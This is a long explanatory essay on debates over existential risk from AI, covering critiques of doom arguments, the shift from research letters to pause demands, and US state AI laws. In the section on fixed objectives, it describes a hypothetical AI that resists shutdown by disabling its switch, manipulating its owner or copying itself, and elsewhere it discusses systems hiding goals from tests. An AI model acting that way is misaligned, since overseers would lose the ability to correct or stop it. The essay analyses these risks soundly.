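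*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related criticism of how Carlsmith divided the question. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could equally list what must go right for humanity to become safe. Perhaps somebody has to find a method that controls systems more capable than people, every leading developer has to use it, and it has to keep working as the systems improve. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of reaching safety is only about 51%. Cautious estimates for each step thus make safety look unlikely, just as they make disaster look unlikely in Carlsmith's list.

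Multiplying probabilities can also exaggerate a risk. A detailed story often feels more plausible than it should, and someone gripped by it may rate every step too highly. Carlsmith admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He also restated the argument with three claims instead of six, but he chose probabilities that gave the same answer, so this was not an independent check. The calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree, and its final percentage deserves much less trust.

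### Losing control without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Most people who can buy coffee have the money because somebody needs their work.

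If AI systems did nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies would stop paying people to do it. A company that kept humans in charge would lose to one that let AI make the decisions. Governments would get their tax revenue from AI profits and would no longer need healthy, educated and fairly contented workers. The companies that gained most could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

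Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have hardly any say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food, and extinction becomes possible. Each step could look like ordinary progress, with output growing rapidly throughout.

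This version of the argument requires AI that can replace people at almost everything, strong competition, and governments that fail to step in while they still can. It doesn't require hidden goals, power-seeking systems or an intelligence explosion, and it could hold even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. Governments are far from certain to fail, because people would start with the votes, the property and the police on their side. Evidence from oil-rich countries offers partial support for the argument. Several governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one.

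If AI systems were obedient and wise, their owners could ask them how to avoid this outcome. But knowing the answer might not be enough, because any company that acted alone would lose business. Similarly, fishing fleets have emptied seas that every captain wanted to preserve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for combining uninterrupted technical progress with a gradual loss of human power. The two may conflict, because mass unemployment could bring in a government that stopped the process, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for the next generation of AI.

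### Misuse by a few

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Only the difficulty of obtaining uranium and plutonium prevented something similar, and nobody knew of that difficulty in advance.

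His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at stopping individuals from causing mass harm and at getting states to cooperate. The hypothesis does not depend on AI, but AI could provide the black ball, for example by guiding an untrained person through making a deadly virus. Even an obedient AI would be dangerous if its owner asked for that kind of help.

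The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who could make such a virus has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. If 10,000 people have the ability, the chance that somebody tries is about 1% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. Wider access can therefore make a technology dangerous even if people's intentions don't change.

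This version of the argument does not require AI to have goals or be superintelligent. It requires that destruction be easy to cause, that a few people want it, and that defences fail. Even then, the result might not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counted the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, and humanity could eventually recover from that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI write that humanity could probably survive misuse, and they regard AI systems that escape control as the greater danger.

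### Whether machines can improve themselves so quickly

In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion assume very rapid growth without enough evidence. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Faster thinking may also achieve little if the work has to wait for experiments, electricity or new factories.

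The disagreement is about how much one improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose an AI system raises its research ability by 10 points, and each later gain is 80% as large as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50 points. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the last, the total passes 570 points after 20 rounds and keeps growing faster. Thorstad expects something closer to the shrinking series.

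Defenders reply that the supply of researchers could also grow explosively, because a company can copy an AI that does research as soon as it has enough chips. Human institutions took about half a century to increase the number of researchers 18-fold, but a company might do it with software in months. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

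Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. It is weaker against the wider argument, because none of the four versions strictly requires an explosion, and even shrinking gains could carry AI well past human ability before they ran out. But if Thorstad is right, people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes the most pessimistic estimates harder to defend.

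### What training is likely to find

MIRI compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting possibilities does not show how likely they are. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new photographs in 2^20 ways, or about a million, and only one is entirely correct. Counting would suggest that the network is almost certain to make a mistake, yet a good network often labels every photograph correctly, because training does not choose at random among all the networks that fit the training examples.

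This is a good objection to any argument that relies on counting alone. Believers in the danger answer that training favours simple solutions, and that a simple goal such as "get a high score" may be easier to learn than "do what people would want on reflection". Their examples from evolution are meant to show this. But this answer replaces the counting argument with a question about how training works, which experiments may be able to settle. A bad result remains possible, but the number of bad goals is not itself evidence that it is likely.

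Dario Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, raises a similar doubt in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He objects to the assumption that an AI model must relentlessly pursue one narrow goal, because models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would kill people just as surely as one that wanted only paperclips.

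He is right about the number of goals, but Amodei's point is about what they are. If a superintelligence had some concern for people among its many motives, it might spare them, since with the resources of the solar system it would lose little by leaving the Earth alone. But people care a little about orangutans, and that has not saved the orangutans' forests, so it would be unwise to rely on such concern.

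### Building in safe objectives

Yann LeCun thinks engineers can design AI systems to avoid the problem. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because of their evolutionary history, which machines do not share. In 2022 LeCun proposed an AI system with fixed, built-in objectives, so that it could act only in ways that satisfied them.

Carlsmith replies that the point about evolution misses the argument. The chess robot needs no instinct for dominance to interfere with its switch, because doing so wins more games. LeCun's proposal for fixed objectives is harder to dismiss. The robot's designers could subtract 100 wins from its score whenever it touched the switch. It would then leave the switch alone, because it could expect 950 wins by doing so and only 900 by disabling it. But to avoid being switched off, it might still persuade the owner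 to go on holiday, or run a copy of itself on another computer. The designers could add a penalty for each of these, but they would have to think of every important trick before a more intelligent system did.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that engineers already design the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans, and that training produces only a model that predicts text. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that accurate prediction sometimes requires planning, for instance when a system has to run an experiment to find out what will happen. Reason's description also doesn't fit today's agents well, because the trained model now does much of the planning itself. LeCun's kind of system might be safer than today's agents, but nobody has yet built one that can do everything they can. He has therefore described a possible way to avoid the danger, but has not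 shown that companies will adopt it.

### Whether anyone can test the argument

Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all work, argues in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and a long fictional story instead of evidence. The charge of unfalsifiability has some merit, because believers can treat a system's misbehavior as confirmation and say that a well-behaved system is hiding its goals.

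Probability theory shows how far this is a fault. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe system would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one would hide its goals well enough to pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls only from 50% to 49%. After a failure, it rises to 83%. This person can consistently treat the two results very differently. But they must still count a pass as some evidence of safety, and their fear should shrink as more systems too weak to hide anything pass harder tests.

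Neither the prediction that AI will kill everyone nor the prediction that everyone will be fine can be tested safely. That doesn't make either improbable, but nobody should hold an untestable claim with 90% confidence on theory alone. Several of the argument's premises can be tested now. Researchers can train a model towards one target and check whether it learned another, see whether it resists shutdown, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. They can also look for hidden goals in the model's weights, where good behaviour during a test would not conceal them.

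## How the existential argument became a demand for restriction

For most of the existential argument's history, people who accepted it wanted more research on making AI safe, and very few asked anyone to stop building it. That changed in about six months, between the end of 2022 and the spring of 2023.

### Asking for research

In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The letter never mentions extinction. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we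 want them to do".

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom signed, and so did LeCun, Jensen Huang and all three founders of DeepMind. Several of them now oppose each other in public, but they could agree in 2015 because more research required none of them to give anything up. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that within days Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

Two years later the institute met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers went on to sign. Under these principles, people should plan for existential risks in proportion to the expected harm, systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", and rival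 teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners. But none of the principles would have stopped a project, whereas the biologists had suspended some of their experiments until they had rules. Even Kurzweil, who had argued against Joy's broad relinquishment, endorsed the AI principles, according to Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021), a hostile commentary that calls them vague.

### Asking for a halt

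Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and had signed the 2015 letter, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She asked why people who feared extinction had hardly considered slowing AI down. In her experience, safety researchers had spent about fifteen years trying to design a benevolent superintelligence, and dismissed as unrealistic the idea of persuading people not to build a dangerous one. She thought it was far from obvious that persuasion was the harder task.

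Grace collected the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI down. One was that careful companies would slow down and reckless ones would overtake them. Another was that campaigning would offend AI researchers, many of whom were friends of the safety researchers and whose goodwill seemed useful. Some people also seemed to hope that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives. Grace replied that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world", so asking them to be cautious was not a betrayal.

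Grace also listed valuable technologies that people had held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and some medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Such cases are good evidence that societies can restrain a potentially lucrative technology, but not that restraint is wise. An accelerationist could cite the strep A ban as an example of caution that kills. Grace was tentative, and wrote that her first guess about whether to slow some AI research was a strong "probably".

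In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories wanted all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatories, and The Decoder found Bengio, Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers among them. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories.

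No leading company paused. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) noted that some people suspected Musk of wanting time to catch up, since he was reportedly about to start an AI laboratory. He did start one that year. The existential argument was only part of the letter, which raised propaganda and job losses before the loss of control of civilisation.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His article in Time that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. ITPro Today described this as a call for American airstrikes but left out that he meant them to enforce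 an international agreement.

On 30 May a much shorter text drew a more powerful group of signatories. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, explains that they wanted to make the subject respectable to discuss. They succeeded partly by leaving out any policy, so that a chief executive building frontier models and a campaigner who wanted to close his company could both sign.

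### What changed minds

People changed their views on how much time was left and whether anything except a halt would work, but none of these texts contained a new argument for the danger. Bostrom had published the main premises by 2014, and many of the people who signed in 2015 knew them well.

MIRI's change is the best documented. MIRI said in a January 2024 strategy update that the research programme it began in 2017 had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". MIRI had always preferred a technical solution to a treaty, because getting every major country to agree would obviously be difficult. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff expected, which suggested that building dangerous systems might take few further discoveries.

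The public reaction was also a surprise. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on Time's website for a week. Later in 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI concluded that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. It wanted an international halt, or at least an "off switch", meaning laws and technical controls to let governments stop AI development quickly if they later decided to.

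Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed. She wrote in the same update that research was MIRI's greater strength, and that work on safety standards was more likely to influence laboratories and regulators over the next few years. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in time, and better evidence that MIRI's own methods had not worked.

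Competition had also changed. The 2015 letter made sense if AI developers were few, cautious and willing to use whatever safety researchers discovered. By 2023 Microsoft and Google were rushing chatbots to market, and the pause letter described "an out-of-control race". A pause also had a clearer target by then. In 2015 a small group could train a leading image classifier on a handful of graphics chips, whereas GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, by Altman's account. Only a few companies could afford that, so a government would know which companies to stop.

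### From a pause to a prohibition

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, and its members held their first protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels that May. The group wants a treaty and an international agency to prevent the training of more powerful general systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. The pause would have no fixed length, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal than to the six-month pause in the letter.

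MIRI hardened its language too. MIRI (2024) stated its objective as "Shut it Down" and predicted that normal political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. It therefore chose to be blunt, and wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private. It wants the ban to last only until people know how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and thinks that never building it would be tragic.

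The Future of Life Institute's "Statement on Superintelligence" of October 2025 has the same structure. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and by September 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed. No head of a leading American AI company signed this statement, though some had signed the extinction statement.

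Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. In 2023 he spoke of guardrails and new institutions. On 18 November 2026, at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He explained that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more secure and helping to repair critical infrastructure.

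Hendrycks came to favour a pause mainly because milder policies had failed politically. This helps in judging the companies' complaints about crude regulation, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

### From the threat to the remedy

Advocates of restriction give four main reasons for moving from the danger to a rule, and the reasons support different rules.

If nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe, a pause is the easier mistake to correct, because governments can lift it and nobody can undo extinction. Lifting it would still come too late for anyone who had died waiting for a cure. This argument supports at least research and testing, and it supports a pause if the extra time would produce knowledge that people could not get while racing to build superintelligence. It doesn't support a permanent ban, which MIRI accepts would throw away much of humanity's future.

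The argument that developers get no second try supports requiring permission, such as a licence, before anyone builds a dangerous system, because penalties afterwards would be useless. Aviation regulators can license an aircraft because they have studied earlier crashes and know what to test. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". An honest licensing office would therefore have to refuse every application to build superintelligence, so licensing would amount to a ban until somebody invented a trustworthy test. Anyone who thinks such tests already exist, or soon will, has good reason to prefer licensing to a ban.

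Another objection is that most people never consented to the risk. The pause letter said that decisions about risking civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A company's shareholders and employees chose to take part, but a farmer in Kenya did not, and would die with everyone else if the gamble failed. This objection has force even if the builders are right that the gamble is a good one, much as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for a beneficial operation.

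But people routinely impose small risks on strangers without asking them, for example by driving, so the complaint depends on the risk being large. It also supports public control rather than any particular decision. If voters around the world approved building superintelligence, they would satisfy the demand for consent without making the machine any safer. The 2025 statement's condition of public support comes from this argument, and its condition of scientific consensus comes from the other three.

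The last reason is that clear warnings may come too late. MIRI does not build demonstrations of frightening AI, partly because it thinks that by the time the most worrying abilities can be shown, "it will be too late". If that is right, governments have to act before they have conclusive evidence, which favours a pause now. If warnings will come in time, it would be better to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, and to build MIRI's off switch so that the pause could start at once.

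This reasoning makes a halt easier to start than to end, because if an AI's calm behaviour can't reassure anyone, it is hard to say what would. MIRI concedes that regulators may struggle to recognise when it is safe to continue. Soares has suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead work on enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into computers. He thinks the risks there are lower and success is easier to recognise.

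The six-month pause fits these reasons worst, although it is the proposal most people remember. Half a year would achieve almost nothing if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, and the pause was hardly needed if alignment is easy. The best argument for it was practical, because a pause would have shown that companies and governments could stop and would have left them with shared rules.

### Training runs, all countries and narrow AI

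Most laws about dangerous products apply when somebody sells or uses them. Advocates of restriction want rules that apply earlier, while a company is training a model, because under the existential argument that is when the flaw arises. Inspectors cannot find a hidden goal by examining a model's weights, and a system with such a goal might copy itself out of the laboratory during testing, before it had any customers.

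Inspectors can count chips, however, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised. Scher and colleagues would therefore set their limits in amounts of computation. Such a limit is more workable than the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", since nobody can measure a model's power before training it. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. As methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same chips, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on AI algorithms. This is a much larger demand than regulating a few enormous data centres, because it limits what scientists may study.

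The demand for worldwide rules follows just as directly. National rules can make a country's own factories safer, but a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They value a national ban mainly as a step towards an international one.

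Narrow AI is exempt because it lacks the abilities that the argument is about. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't make plans or understand what an off switch is. Hendrycks would exempt it, as well as voice models. The exemption answers the complaint that a pause would end all progress in AI, but less completely than it would have in 2023. General models now do much of the mathematics and programming that people want from AI, and a pause would stop those models from improving.

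In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare MIRI's *The Problem* with Andreessen's manifesto and a statement from DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded to study the harms AI already causes. They conclude that fear of extinction pushes governments towards centralised control led by experts, and leaves too little room for democratic choice or flexible rules. They are right about the centralisation, since a worldwide limit on chips is hard to imagine without it. Their claim that each group treats AI's path as predetermined is less convincing, because a campaign to stop superintelligence assumes that people can still choose. One text per group also can't show much about the groups, and on the restrictive side the sample leaves out the 2025 statement's requirement of public support.

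### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If extinction is bad enough, even a minute chance of it might seem to justify any measure to prevent it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives. Critics object that nobody can estimate probabilities so finely, and that a person who reasons this way could defend a police state based on a guess.

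The objection is sound, but few prominent advocates of restriction need such numbers. Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% chance of extinction and note that governments routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people would be alarming even if nobody cared about future generations.

Tiny probabilities also can't justify restriction in particular, because both sides can cite them. There may, for example, be a one-in-a-billion chance that a pause will leave humanity without the AI it needed to stop an asteroid. The reply does depend on 10% being a reasonable estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can accept all the reasoning about irreversible harm and still think a worldwide ban absurd.

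### Why the same fear makes others build

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built AI despite fearing it. Altman wrote in February 2023 that it was not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Few advocates of restriction want it stopped forever, so the important word is "possible". According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has likewise indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

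Grace tested this reasoning with a simple game. Two sides each have ten units of value, and building AI costs one unit. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. If they survive and only one side has built, it takes all ten of the other's units. The average results for one side are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

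Each side does best by copying the other, since building yields −6 rather than −10 if the rival builds, but holding back is better if the rival holds back. Fear of a rival therefore justifies racing only if the rival will actually race, and two sides that fear each other can both end up at −6 when they could have had 0 by holding back.

The result changes with the probability of disaster. With these payoffs, a side should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Someone who accepted a 10% risk would therefore race. But in this game extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If extinction were ten times as bad as losing, building while the other side held back would make sense only below about 8%. At 10%, each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, and would otherwise build.

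Grace's game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which favors racing. In a more detailed model, she let each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumed that each side got half the benefit of the other's safety work. In one plausible case, the best choice was to put all effort into safety, even against a rival who put in none and with only a 7% chance that an unaligned system would cause doom. That side would lose the race but make the winner's AI much less dangerous. Grace doubted that her models were very good, and found that small changes in the assumptions could reverse the conclusion.

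The games show that "someone else will build it" is an incomplete argument. It holds only if the chance of disaster is low enough, the rival cannot be persuaded to stop, and there is some reason to think the company making the argument would build more safely. The games do not show that the companies were wrong to build, since their founders may have judged their rivals correctly.

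## Other grounds for restriction, and the contest over US policy

Many people who want to curb AI have never worried about superintelligence. They object to how companies already use AI, or they expect it to take jobs, harm children or spoil the places where they live. Some think talk of extinction hinders their efforts. In American politics, their complaints have mattered at least as much as the existential argument, especially in a long fight over whether states may write their own AI laws.

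### Complaints about AI as it is

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, four researchers cited in the letter rejected it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with it. They said the letter ignored underpaid workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of fake text and images, and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for what their products produce.

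Bias is the harm researchers have measured best. Many American hospitals used a program to choose which patients should get extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that removing this error would raise the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 18% to 47%. Safety researchers would call the mistake a failure of outer alignment, because the developers chose the wrong target. But no limit on computing power would cover such a small program.

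Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a democratic socialist, is mainly concerned about jobs. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That estimate deserves little weight, because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work machines could do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had better evidence from payroll records. They found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, though AI may not be the only cause. Sanders also asks who will keep the gains from AI, and he wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Hollywood's writers won some protection without a law when the studios agreed, after a 148-day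 strike in 2023, that they could not make writers use AI.

Andreessen warns that licences would concentrate power over AI, but these critics think the market has already done so. Schneier on Security recommends enforcing existing rules that limit corporate power and creating a publicly run AI project to compete with the private ones.

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son grew attached to one of them and died by suicide. A year later the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. California then passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

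Data centres anger people who may have no opinion about AI itself. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Utilities may recover the cost of new lines and power stations from all their customers, so neighbours fear higher bills. The complaint about water is weaker nationally, since the same researchers estimated that data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, a tiny share of US water use. However, one large site can strain a dry county's supply. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres.

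Other people object to machines taking over human roles, however well they perform. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer should never be a judge or a psychotherapist, because those roles require one person to understand another. Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI, like the industrial revolution in Leo XIII's time, posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. On the American right, Joe Allen, the transhumanism editor of Steve Bannon's broadcast *War Room*, regards merging people with machines as an attack on humanity. Bannon also shares Sanders's worry about work, and warned in 2025 that AI would wipe out entry-level jobs for people under 30.

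These complaints call for different rules, and a pause in frontier training would answer few of them completely.

| Complaint | Rules that would address it | Effect of pausing frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Tests before use and a right to appeal | Almost none, since existing programs would stay in use |
| Lost jobs and lower wages | Union contracts, taxes, a shorter week | Would slow the arrival of more capable replacements |
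| Concentrated power | Competition law, a public alternative | Uncertain, since it might protect today's leaders |
| Harm to children | Age limits, design rules, liability | Almost none |
| Data centres | Local limits, making owners pay for the grid | Would reduce demand for new ones |
| Machines in human roles | Bans on particular uses | Little, since existing models already fill some of them |

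### Distraction and advertising

Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethics research at Google and helped write the 2023 statement, criticized the pause letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She argues that politicians and journalists have limited attention, and that an imaginary disaster will use it up.

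Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and attack the ideas behind the fear. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the wish to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century British and American eugenics, and that the old prejudices survive in the movement. On this account, accelerationists and doomers are closely related, since both expect machines of almost unlimited power and justify their aims by the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

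The history partly supports them. Max More, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued on the same email list in the 1990s, and Prospect reports that Andreessen has called himself a "TESCREAList". Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins do not show that it is false. Someone could reject all seven philosophies and still doubt that anyone can control a machine more capable than people. The gradual disempowerment argument, for instance, is mostly about wages and taxes.

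Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they object to building a system whose uses nobody has defined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what traffic it will carry, but nobody can list everything an AGI might do. Gebru and Torres would rather see researchers work on defined tasks for which they can write safety procedures. MIRI's researchers would not restrict narrow AI either, so the two groups would permit much the same kinds of program despite their strong dislike of each other.

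The charge that these warnings are advertising is aimed mainly at the companies. A chief executive who warns that his product could end the world is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Gebru and colleagues added that such language encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for harms its builders caused. Their point about blame is a good one, but in 2023 they also treated "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, a view that has become hard to defend since AI began producing mathematical proofs. Advertising also can't explain why campaigners who want to shut the companies down give the same warnings.

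Researchers have tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the effect could go either way. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, AI ethics and AI safety must compete for it, but if a frightening story makes people care more about AI in general, both could gain. He cites Grunewald, who found that attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the 2023 letters, though much else was happening at the time. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety made people more willing to support work on AI ethics. Häggström mainly sympathizes with the safety side, but larger experiments are consistent with the evidence he cites. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with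 more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, which found that reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about present harms.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed some of the early signatories of the pause letter and found a wider range of motives than the letter's critics had supposed. Relatively few of them expected AI to become an imminent threat to humanity.

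Some remedies would serve both groups. Laws that protect employees who report dangerous practices and rules that require companies to report serious accidents help whether the danger is a biased hiring program or a model that conceals its goals. Neither group gets everything it wants from such rules, and a legislature with time for only one AI bill still has to choose between their priorities. But choosing between them is ordinary political bargaining, not a reason for anyone to avoid discussing extinction.

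### The states act first

Worry about catastrophe led directly to California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Developers of the largest models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that failed to comply.

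Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September after heavy lobbying. He objected that it singled out the biggest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. AI ethics researchers often make the same point. It is a weak reason for a veto, because a law against one danger need not cover the others.

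A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of sales for a company with $10 billion in sales. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. The act will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

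Both laws give the public information, but neither requires a company to get permission before it trains a model, as a licensing law would. The information could still matter, because a legislature that wanted to impose a pause would need to know what accidents each company had had.

Other states followed with narrower bills than those their governors had earlier blocked, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026). By June 2026 they were examining how chatbots treat children and how employers use AI, as well as what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

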